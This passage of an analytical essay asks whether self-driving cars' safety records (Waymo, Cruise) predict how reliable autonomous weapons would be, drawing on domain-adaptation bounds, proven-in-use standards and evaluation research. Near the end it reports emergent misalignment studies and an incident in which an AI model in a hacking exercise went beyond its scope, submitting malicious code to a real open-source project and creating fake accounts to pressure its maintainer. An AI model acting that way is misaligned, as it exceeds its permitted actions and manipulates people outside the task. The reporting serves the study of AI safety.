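new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

The old and new errors are the proportions of cases the rule gets wrong in the old and new conditions, respectively.

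D measures how far the two sets of conditions differ. Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree with each other at some rate in the old conditions and at some rate in the new ones. D is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. It is 0 if the conditions are identical and 1 if some pair always agrees in the old conditions and never agrees in the new.

λ is the error of the best single rule for both sets of conditions. To find it, add each available rule's old error to its new error, and take the smallest total.

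If the old error is 1%, D is 3% and λ is 2%, the new error is at most 6%. D tends to rise when the mix of situations changes, and λ rises when the right response changes, because no single rule can be right in both places if identical scenes need different answers. Suppose again that 10% of the new miles are in snow and none of the old ones were. If the system could have learned either of two rules that always disagree in snow and agree everywhere else, D is at least 10%, so the bound doesn't rule out the system getting every snowy case wrong.

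The theorem assumes a fixed rule from a fixed family, a choice between two answers, and mistakes that all count the same. Driving does not fit these assumptions well, because companies update the software, each decision affects what the car meets next, and a needless stop is not as bad as hitting a child. Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled data, such as camera footage of the new city, if the footage is representative. They cannot calculate λ without knowing some of the right answers in the new conditions, and researchers often assume that it is small. A large neural network can also represent so many rules that D may be close to 1, in which case the bound does not rule out any error rate.

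The bound is only an upper limit, so this does not mean the system will fail. But a good record reduces only the first of its three terms, and learning anything about the other two requires studying the new conditions.

### School buses

In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. The company described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which is often the right response but is wrong when a school bus has its stop arm out. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and set off again while the red lights were still flashing.

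All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault. Waymo's engineers found it in October while analysing a rise in the number of school buses the cars passed. The company installed new software on every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The crash record could not have revealed this fault, because there were no crashes. The miles driven before August could not have revealed it either, because the cars did not yet behave this way. The driver had changed rather than the roads, but the effect on the record was the same as if the roads had changed. Waymo found the problem because it was also counting how often its cars passed school buses, a much more specific measure than crashes per mile.

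Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo refused a request to suspend service around schools because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district had counted 23 violations, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

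At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB investigators found that on 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

In November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate, because most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

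### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests left some cars waiting for an answer.

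Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data cited in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). People had to retrieve the cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA.

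A system that copes well on most days can fail suddenly when demand exceeds its capacity. If 70 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 140 between them. Hardly anybody waits when 100 requests arrive each minute, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 cars a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are stopped in the road.

The average record did not show this risk. It does not count a car that blocks an ambulance as a crash, and a rate per mile does not show what happens when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. Experience from earlier power cuts was misleading too, because Waymo's procedure had worked well in smaller ones, when fewer signals were dark at once.

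Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures. If the cars now request confirmation less often, the queue should be shorter, but they will also cross dark junctions with fewer human checks than when they built up their safety record.

### Cruise's pedestrian crash

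On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision, according to an engineering analysis described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The Cruise car slowed slightly, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

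Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some crashes so that they would not block traffic. In filings quoted by Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*, the company told regulators that the software had misclassified this crash as a sideways collision. Pulling over is sensible after a sideways scrape, but the car should stay still when a person is on the ground in front of it or beneath it.

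Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A fleet that drove Waymo's 271 million miles would still have about a one-in-15 chance of never encountering a flaw that appears once every 100 million miles. Cruise could therefore easily have had a good average record despite this flaw. Engineers might have found it sooner by asking what the car would do with somebody underneath it and staging that crash with a dummy.

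California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. According to NHTSA, it updated its supervised test cars over the air and said it would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

### Why a fleet fails together

Waymo and Cruise both said in their recall reports for these faults that 100% of the vehicles were affected, because cars with the same software share every flaw in it.

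If 1,000 human drivers meet the same unusual junction, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten will make an error, and rarely fewer than four or more than 17. If 1,000 identical cars meet it instead, and there is a 1% chance that their shared software cannot handle it, the expected number of errors is still ten. But there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000. The cars' record would therefore nearly always be spotless, whether or not the risk of 1,000 errors was acceptable.

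Real cars are not quite so uniform, because they approach a junction at different angles and in different traffic. Most of the dark signals in San Francisco caused no trouble. But on 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Failures can also make one another worse. During the power cut some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that such blockages are hard to clear if remote workers treat each car as independent.

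Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct the whole fleet at once. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,067 human drivers that fast. A fleet of identical weapons would have both the advantage and the drawback of shared software, but 12 days would be a long time to wait for a correction during a battle.

### New cities and new roads

Defenders of the driving record can reply that it has held up as Waymo entered new cities. Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury, up to June 2026, support them:

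| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rates differ between areas by a factor of less than 1.7, while human drivers' rates vary far more. Austin and Atlanta are the newest of the five areas, and the reductions there are larger than in Phoenix, where Waymo started. Atlanta's figure is based on only about seven crashes, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is still a 74% reduction. This is good evidence that the cars' ability to avoid injuries does not depend on the details of one city.

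The table is weaker evidence about cities in general, because Waymo chooses where and when to operate. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, after closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It publishes crash comparisons for only five areas, since the others have too few miles. The table therefore shows that a cautious company can extend its record to places it has prepared for. An early video of a Waymo passing a school bus also came from Atlanta, so the fall in injury crashes there did not mean that the cars had adapted to everything in the city.

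Freeways proved harder for Waymo, which began offering rides on them in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its procedures and resumed. After the seven incursions in the Bay Area in May, it stopped again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November its cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents, though Rivers reports that none caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere.

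Small steps arguably helped here, since Waymo and the regulator noticed the failures and withdrew the cars. But Waymo twice returned to freeways with a fix that proved inadequate, and its record on city streets did not help it judge whether the fix would work. Extending a system in small steps is reasonable if somebody measures safety in the new conditions separately, instead of adding the new miles to an already good record, and has the power to reverse the step.

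It also helps if failures give some warning before they hurt anyone. A car that enters a closed lane usually gets out again without hitting a worker, so Waymo could learn from 11 incidents in which nobody was injured. An army could also extend its use of a tank-hunting drone in stages, from open desert to farmland and then to the edge of a town. But if the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and fires, it may kill the farmer before anyone knows there is a problem.

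## What must be shared for a record to count in another task

Premise 3, the relevance assumption, is an argument by analogy. In both driving and using force, a machine takes in sensor data, works out what is around it and acts within seconds, and a mistake can kill somebody. AI has been safer than people at driving, so perhaps it would also be safer at using force. But any two tasks have something in common, so anyone who uses the analogy has to say which similarities matter and why. Waymo's trouble on freeways shows that a good record may not carry over even to a different kind of road.

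### Which systems count as similar

People usually estimate how often a new system will fail from how often similar systems have failed. But every system belongs to many groups of similar systems, and these groups have different failure rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

A proposed drone that would pick out armed men in a city is an AI system that steers a machine among people, like a Waymo. It is also a weapon with an image classifier, and it is a new military system on its first deployment. We would expect a different failure rate from each description. Even if we settle on driverless cars as the comparison, the failure rate is worse if we include Uber and Cruise than if we count Waymo alone.

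The usual advice is to choose the narrowest group that still has enough data. The narrowest group for this drone is its own engagements, but it has had none yet, so someone has to choose a wider group and justify the choice.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test for arguments from one case to another in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). In the familiar case, the features both cases share must have a known link to the feature we want to infer. There must also be reason to think the same link could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

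One reason Waymo's cars are safe is that they never drive drunk, tired or distracted. This passes both parts of Bartha's test, because exhaustion also causes soldiers to make mistakes, and a machine would not make them. It is the best part of the analogy, and Schneider relied on it when he compared the drones to a sleep-deprived human. But it only supports the claim that a machine would avoid some human errors, and leaves open how many new ones it would make.

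Self-driving cars are also designed to avoid hitting anything, so a car can brake for a person in the road without identifying that person as a nurse or a soldier. A weapon that attacks people has to distinguish between the two, and a driving record is not evidence that it can.

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel described a circularity problem. To know that two cases are alike in the ways that matter, we may already need to know how the new case turns out, and then we no longer need the old one. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, which leaves open which animal is the better guide to humans. Steel proposes comparing only the steps in the disease process at which the species are likely to differ. Researchers can study how human liver cells process the poison without waiting to see whether people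 get cancer.

Weapons testers could similarly check, without firing a shot, whether a classifier recognises half-hidden people as well in rubble as on a pavement. This would avoid the circularity for perception, but not for deciding whether a person is a lawful target, because driving has no matching step.

### What to keep and what to measure again

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, formalized this kind of step-by-step comparison mathematically. They define transportability as a licence to transfer a causal effect found in experiments to a new population, where researchers can only observe. The researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every place where the two populations might differ. A procedure then determines whether the effect can be transferred and, if so, what they need to measure in each population.

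Reweighting a crash record for a new city is a simple case of the same idea, because the company measures that city's mix of streets but keeps the old crash rate for each kind of street.

A driving record is not an experiment, so the theorems do not apply to it directly, but the bookkeeping is still useful. Suppose a weapon can attack wrongly in two ways. It can misperceive the scene, for example by taking a shovel for a rifle, or it can perceive the scene correctly and misjudge whether the person is a lawful target. Suppose also that driving has shown misperception to happen in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and that the weapon's perception really does work in the same way. If q is the rate of misjudgment, the total failure rate is about

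0.0001 + q.

If q is also 1 in 10,000, the total is 1 in 5,000. If q is 1 in 20, the total is about 1 in 20, and the excellent perception hardly matters. More driving could make our estimate of the first term more precise, but it would not help us estimate q. The Ben-David bound has the same limitation, since a good record reduces only one of its terms.

### Driving and force compared

| | Driving | Using force |
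|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Roads with standard signs, lanes and rules | Fields, streets and buildings, often damaged, and people who may be hiding |
| Available actions | Steer, speed up, slow down, stop | Attack, hold fire, warn, keep watching |
| What counts as failure | Nearly any crash that hurts somebody | Attacking the wrong people, causing excessive harm, or missing a real threat |
| Feedback | Constant, with many near misses and police reports | Rare, and often hidden under rubble |
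| Safe fallback | Usually to stop and ask for help | Sometimes to hold fire |
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and other road users | Civilians, enemy soldiers and the weapon's own side |

The change in what counts as failure weakens the analogy between driving and lethal force the most. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on how to argue that a system is safe, concludes that when a system's requirements change a little, tests of the earlier version generally provide no evidence about the requirements that changed. Nearly all the requirements change between driving and using force. Some have no counterpart in driving, since, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), a self-driving car is "neither designed nor expected" to make moral decisions.

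How much a weapon's fallback differs from a car's depends on the weapon. A drone that hunts tanks can fly on when it can't identify a target with confidence, and holding fire is then about as safe as stopping a car. A ship's gun has targets that are easy to identify, but it has no safe fallback when a missile is coming in, because holding fire may lose the ship. A drone in a city can hold fire safely, but its targets are much harder to identify. So the analogy with driving is weak for different reasons with different weapons.

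Who is at risk also affects how hard a developer works on safety. Passengers can stop riding in a dangerous car, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. Civilians in a war zone can do neither. Horowitz partly answers this by pointing out that commanders' lives depend on their weapons. That gives them a strong reason to reject weapons that miss the enemy or hit their own troops, but a weaker reason to reject weapons that hit other people.

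### The same software in a different job

The reliability of a program depends on how people use it, so the relevance assumption can fail even in the same-system version of the argument, where it looks safest because the program is the same. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people can run an identical program and have different chances of failure, because one of them often enters the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

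Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults hardly matter while the use stays the same, but one of them could cause a failure every day in a different job.

Something like this destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, recount that its engineers had reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, an older rocket that succeeded in 113 of its 116 launches and never failed because of this unit. They also cut back on testing because the unit had worked so well. The software did not guard against very large values of one variable, linked to horizontal motion, because Ariane 4 could not produce them, so even another thousand Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. Ariane 5 gained horizontal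 speed much faster, and both the main and the backup computer crashed.

How a system is used can also change without anyone deciding it should. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. Schäbe and Braband estimate, from rough assumptions, that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first accident.

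In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2013) warns that a radically different pattern of use can bring "a massive increase in failure rate". He adds that the estimate is much less sensitive to the change if testers have deliberately exercised all the program's branches fairly evenly. Engineers can list the branches of conventional software, but this approach is harder to apply to a large neural network, which runs much the same calculations whatever the input.

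When the same system does both jobs, its record in one is evidence only about the abilities both jobs use. If a language model has summarised thousands of intelligence reports accurately, it can probably read a report about a possible target accurately too. But its summaries do not show how often it would be wrong about whether to attack.

### The same technology or the same developer

In the version of the argument that relies on shared technology, Waymo's driving record mainly shows that software built on neural networks can be safer than people at a task where mistakes kill. It does not show how often such software succeeds, because Cruise and Uber used the same general kind of technology without the same success. Besides the technology, Waymo had detailed maps, remote helpers and years of practice on the streets where its cars would work.

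The same-developer version resembles an argument engineers use. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes how assessors, for example in the nuclear industry, sometimes treat the failure rates of all systems from one development process as draws from a single distribution. They estimate that distribution from the old systems' records and treat the new system as one more draw. The paper warns that the old experience must be entirely appropriate to the new system, which is hard to show for software.

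But Waymo has one product. However precisely we measure its failure rate, one product shows very little about how widely the results of Waymo's methods would vary. A good process can also have a bad result. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) make this point in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* even about a new system that does the same job as the old one.

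A developer can take good habits from one task to another, such as Waymo's practice of counting warning signs as well as crashes. A weapons maker could do the same, but it would have fewer harmless mistakes to learn from.

The double-standard version needs none of this, because it uses the car as a precedent rather than as evidence.

### Why more miles barely help

A simple calculation shows how much a doubtful analogy weakens a good record. Suppose that, if the driving record is relevant, a weapon would attack wrongly in 1 of 10,000 engagements. If the record is not relevant, it would do so in 1 of 10. We think the two possibilities are equally likely. The expected failure rate is

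0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05005,

or about 5%. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Suppose the cars then drive so much further, and so safely, that the first rate falls to 1 in a million. The expected failure rate falls from 5.005% to 5.00005%.

The extra miles do not change the 0.5 either. Waymo's cars would have built up the same record whether or not driving is a good guide to force, so the record cannot help us to tell which is true. Changing the 0.5 makes a large difference:

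| Probability that the record is relevant | Expected failure rate, if a relevant record implies 1 in 10,000 | Expected failure rate, if a relevant record implies 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 0.020% | 0.010% |

To get the expected failure rate down to 1 in 1,000, we would have to be about 99.1% sure that the driving record is relevant. Even if the record implied no failures at all, we would have to be 99% sure. The quality of the record therefore matters little until we have almost no doubt about its relevance.

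These numbers are invented, and 1 in 10 may be too pessimistic. If the weapon would fail in only 1 of 1,000 engagements even when the driving record is irrelevant, the expected failure rate at even odds is 0.055%. But the weapon would then be reliable whether or not it resembled a car, and only evidence about the weapon could show that. Relevance is also a matter of degree, but even with intermediate possibilities included, the average depends mostly on those with high failure rates.

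Evidence from the new task can change the 50% probability that the driving record is relevant. Ten engagements without a wrongful attack are almost certain if the record is relevant, and have a 35% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing them raises the probability of relevance to 74% and cuts the expected failure rate to 2.6%. Fifty such engagements raise the probability to 99.5% and cut the rate to 0.06%, lower than any amount of driving could bring it.

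Fifty engagements is far fewer than the 3,000 that the rule of three requires for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The number is so low because the calculation allows only two failure rates, and 1 in 10 is easy to rule out. If the bad possibility were 1 in 100, we would need about 230 engagements to bring the expected rate below 1 in 1,000. If we started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, we would need about 1,000 engagements. Researchers can also measure whether systems that behave safely in one task tend to do so in another, which would at least put some evidence behind the 0.5.

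### What an old record is worth after a change

Littlewood and colleagues worked out a worst-case version of this calculation. They imagined an operator who replaces an old safety system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with a new one that is supposed to be better. The job and the plant stay the same. If the old system fails with probability p each time the plant needs it, and c is the operator's confidence that the new system is no worse, then

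expected failure rate of the new system ≤ 1 − (1 − p) × c.

The formula makes the worst-case assumption that if the new system is worse than the old one, it fails every time. With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90%, the limit is about 10%, a hundred times the old failure rate, even though the task has not changed.

Tests of the new system bring the limit down quickly. In one example, the operator also has a 1% doubt that the old system was as good as 1 in 1,000, so the limit starts at 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. More tests cannot take it below 0.1% unless the operator has reason to think that both systems might be free of faults.

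The paper also shows that an operator can be too optimistic even when certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one. This can happen if the operator starts from the old system's range of likely failure rates and updates it with the new test results. That might seem cautious, but the improvement may have turned terrible systems into mediocre ones, and a mediocre system is more likely than a terrible one to pass the tests and go unnoticed.

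A change of conditions has similar effects. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a driverless car that stays in the same city from winter to summer. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. The benefit also levelled off. After 200 summer situations without a failure, an assessor could be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raised that only to 89.9%. If replacing one summer observation takes about eight winter ones, replacing one observation of the use of force must take far more driving observations, and nobody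 knows how to calculate how many.

Salako and colleagues found that, in the worst case, more old evidence can increase the amount of new evidence needed. In their example, a company has tested a car in one city and wants to use it in another. It already has good reasons to think the car is very safe in both cities and is 95% confident that the second is no more dangerous than the first. It wants to show that the car kills at most once every 100 million miles in the second city. A few hundred million miles without a death in the first city reduce the number of miles it needs in the second. But as the miles in the first city run into the billions, that number starts to rise again, without limit.

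This happens because a very long clean record suggests that the car is nearly perfect in the first city, and the company's assumptions don't rule out a car that is nearly perfect there and poor in the second. Each extra clean mile in the first city makes such a car more likely relative to one that is merely good in both. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but Ariane's navigation software did work flawlessly on one rocket and then fail on the next.

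This research also supports moving in small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises Bishop and colleagues' proposal for "confidence bootstrapping". A company deploys its cars in stages and, at each stage, relies only on a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. Safe operation then justifies a stronger prediction for the next stage, because the new evidence comes from the task that the system will go on doing.

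### "Proven in use"

Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a component whose past record makes it "proven in use" can be exempt from some of the usual design requirements. According to 2005 guidance from the IEC, the standards body, reproduced on a help page from the automation equipment maker Omron, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close" to them. If they differ in any way, somebody must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough.

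The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". Users need evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", records of hours in use and software revisions, and a formal system for separating dangerous failures from safe ones. Schäbe and Braband add that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix, so a company that updates its cars as often as Waymo does would have trouble relying on its past record.

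Specialists disagree about whether the standard is too strict or too lax. Salako and colleagues read it as requiring an identical system in identical conditions, which they think one could reasonably call draconian. They argue that small changes rarely ruin a system, so the old record is still evidence, though a little weaker. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, worries that assessors will accept conditions as "sufficiently similar" when they are not.

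He imagines a temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The plants that use it occasionally overheat and shut down, and the sensor then restarts. The maker fits replacement chips and sells the sensor to a plant that runs very hot for a few hours every day. In the heat, the new chips produce more error messages, the software runs out of space to record them, and the sensor fails about every two weeks. The plant could tolerate only one failure in ten years. An assessor had approved the sale because every temperature was within the sensor's specification.

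Bishop agrees that it is "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same, and doubts that the old record can support any claim if they differ. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, complained that the standard's annex on statistics was sparse and sometimes misleading. IEC (2026) has revised that annex for a third edition, adding explanations and examples of "proven in use", and voting on it closed on 13 November.

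Robots raise similar problems. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 workshop where British regulators and safety bodies discussed the difficulty of repurposing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits.

Nobody has to apply IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, to an autonomous weapon. If someone did, a driving record would not qualify the weapon as proven in use under either the strict or the lax reading, because the conditions, the definition of failure and probably the software would differ. Salako and colleagues' case for leniency would not help, because it is about small changes.

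## Whether safe behaviour in one task predicts it in another

Researchers can test the relevance assumption directly by checking whether the people or systems that did well in one task also did well in the other, if enough of them have a record in both. Nobody can do this for driving and the use of force, because no group of systems has done both. But researchers have studied other pairs of tasks, first with people and more recently with language models.

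A system's ability and its conduct might each carry over from one task to another. Ability is what the system can do, such as telling a rifle from a shovel. Conduct is how it behaves when it has a chance to do wrong, for example whether it follows its orders when breaking them would finish the job sooner. Researchers test ability by setting problems with known answers and making them harder until the system fails. To test conduct, they have to give the system a chance to break a rule and something to gain by breaking it, preferably without revealing that it is a test.

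Waymo's safety record mainly measures its software's driving ability. The software only drives, and nobody has given it a task that it could finish faster by attacking a bystander, so the record offers little evidence of whether it would do so.

### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran a five-year inquiry into children's character at Teachers College, Columbia University. They gave schoolchildren chances to cheat and deceive in different situations and published the results in *Studies in Deceit* in 1928. Honesty depended heavily on the situation. A child who cheated in one kind of test was often honest in another, and correlations between different kinds of test were low.

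Supervision also affected whether pupils cheated. Time reported that May described tests on 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, in which 3% cheated even while instructors watched them closely. Cheats took advantage when the instructors left the room or stopped paying attention.

Psychologists have argued ever since about whether there is also a general trait of honesty. J. B. Maller tested statistically whether a single factor could explain the correlations between measures of character. Later critics pointed out that one short test is a poor measure of a person, so low correlations between single tests don't rule out such a trait.

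Some arithmetic shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that any two honesty tests have a correlation of r, and that we average a child's results over k tests. The correlation between that average and one further test is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between any two honesty tests is 0.2, one test accounts for only 4% of the differences between children on another. The average of ten tests correlates at 0.38 with an eleventh, and no number of tests could raise this above 0.45. But the average of ten tests correlates at 0.71 with the average of another ten. We could therefore learn a lot about a child's honesty in general and still be unable to predict what the child would do in one particular situation.

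A driving record counts as a single test in this calculation, however many miles it covers.

### Credit scores and car crashes

American car insurers use customers' credit histories to predict their claims. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, found in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) that the scores predict both how many claims customers make and the total cost of those claims, according to a passage quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *FTC sees credit scoring as valid tool* (2007). The scores do this even though paying a bill on time has very little in common with braking for a pedestrian, which makes the analogy look much worse than the one between driving and force.

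A record in one task can be informative about another that looks nothing like it. Insurers could compare the credit histories and claims of the same customers, so they did not have to argue about which similarities mattered. An army that wanted to use a driving record in this way would need data on many systems that had been used for both driving and combat.

An insurer can profit from a fairly weak correlation. If customers with low scores claim somewhat more on average, it can charge them more, even though many of them never crash. A commander, however, needs to know that a particular weapon will very rarely attack the wrong people.

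One critic, quoted by insideARM, said the regulator's report "fell short of the Commission's gold standard for rigor and completeness". Another objection was about fairness. African-American and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, and the regulator could not develop a model that reduced these differences and predicted as well, although it did not rule one out. In Consumers Union's *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007), the attorney Norma Garcia objected that people with "spotless driving records" could pay more because of their credit. She wanted insurers to base premiums on the risk of an accident itself. Her position is close to that of a military tester who accepts only weapons trials as evidence about weapons.

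### Predicting what a language model can do

The best evidence that an AI system's ability carries over predictably between tasks comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They gave 15 language models about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks. They also rated each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, for how much it required abilities such as logical reasoning or knowledge of fields such as social science.

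A model's results then give it a level on each scale. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail despite its high level on the third scale, because the question requires a level of 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right. They scored the predictions using a measure called AUROC. If one question the model got right and one it got wrong are picked at random, the AUROC is the chance that the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

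The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, averaged across the models. It still scored 0.81 when the researchers kept whole tasks out of its training data, and 0.75 when they kept out whole benchmarks, which are collections of tasks. The drop was largest for models that reason at length before answering. Predicting from a model's average score alone, the nearest thing here to a crash rate, gets 0.5 because the average is the same for every question.

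These results support the same-system version of the argument from driving, at least for ability. They also show that the record would have to cover the demands of the new task. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to training data that did not cover enough combinations of demands. A driving record has the same gap for any demand that is not part of driving, such as judging whether a person is a lawful target.

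The predictions are also too imprecise for weapons. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about four percentage points on average, so they cannot show that a system fails in at most one engagement in 1,000. A model's level on a scale is the difficulty at which it succeeds only half the time. The questions were exam-like, and few required a model to act in a changing situation. The study also did not cover conduct.

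### When bad training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a later paper by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), found that the damage is broad but uneven, so a model with the same narrow training does much worse on some questions than on others. None of the training schedules they tried taught a model the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. The changes on unrelated questions overlapped a good deal with the changes on the training material, which may be why the behaviour spreads.

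The unevenness was partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training to predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. Testers might therefore be able to work out in advance where to look for damage.

These experiments are about training, so they don't show that a model with a bad record in one job will misbehave in another. They matter because an army that wanted to use a general-purpose model in a weapon would probably retrain it first. The model's good record at summarising reports would then belong to an earlier version, and the retraining could have changed its behaviour in ways nobody intended. The studies did not test driving software, which is much less general.

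### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off, which AISI says does not reflect how the public uses such models. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

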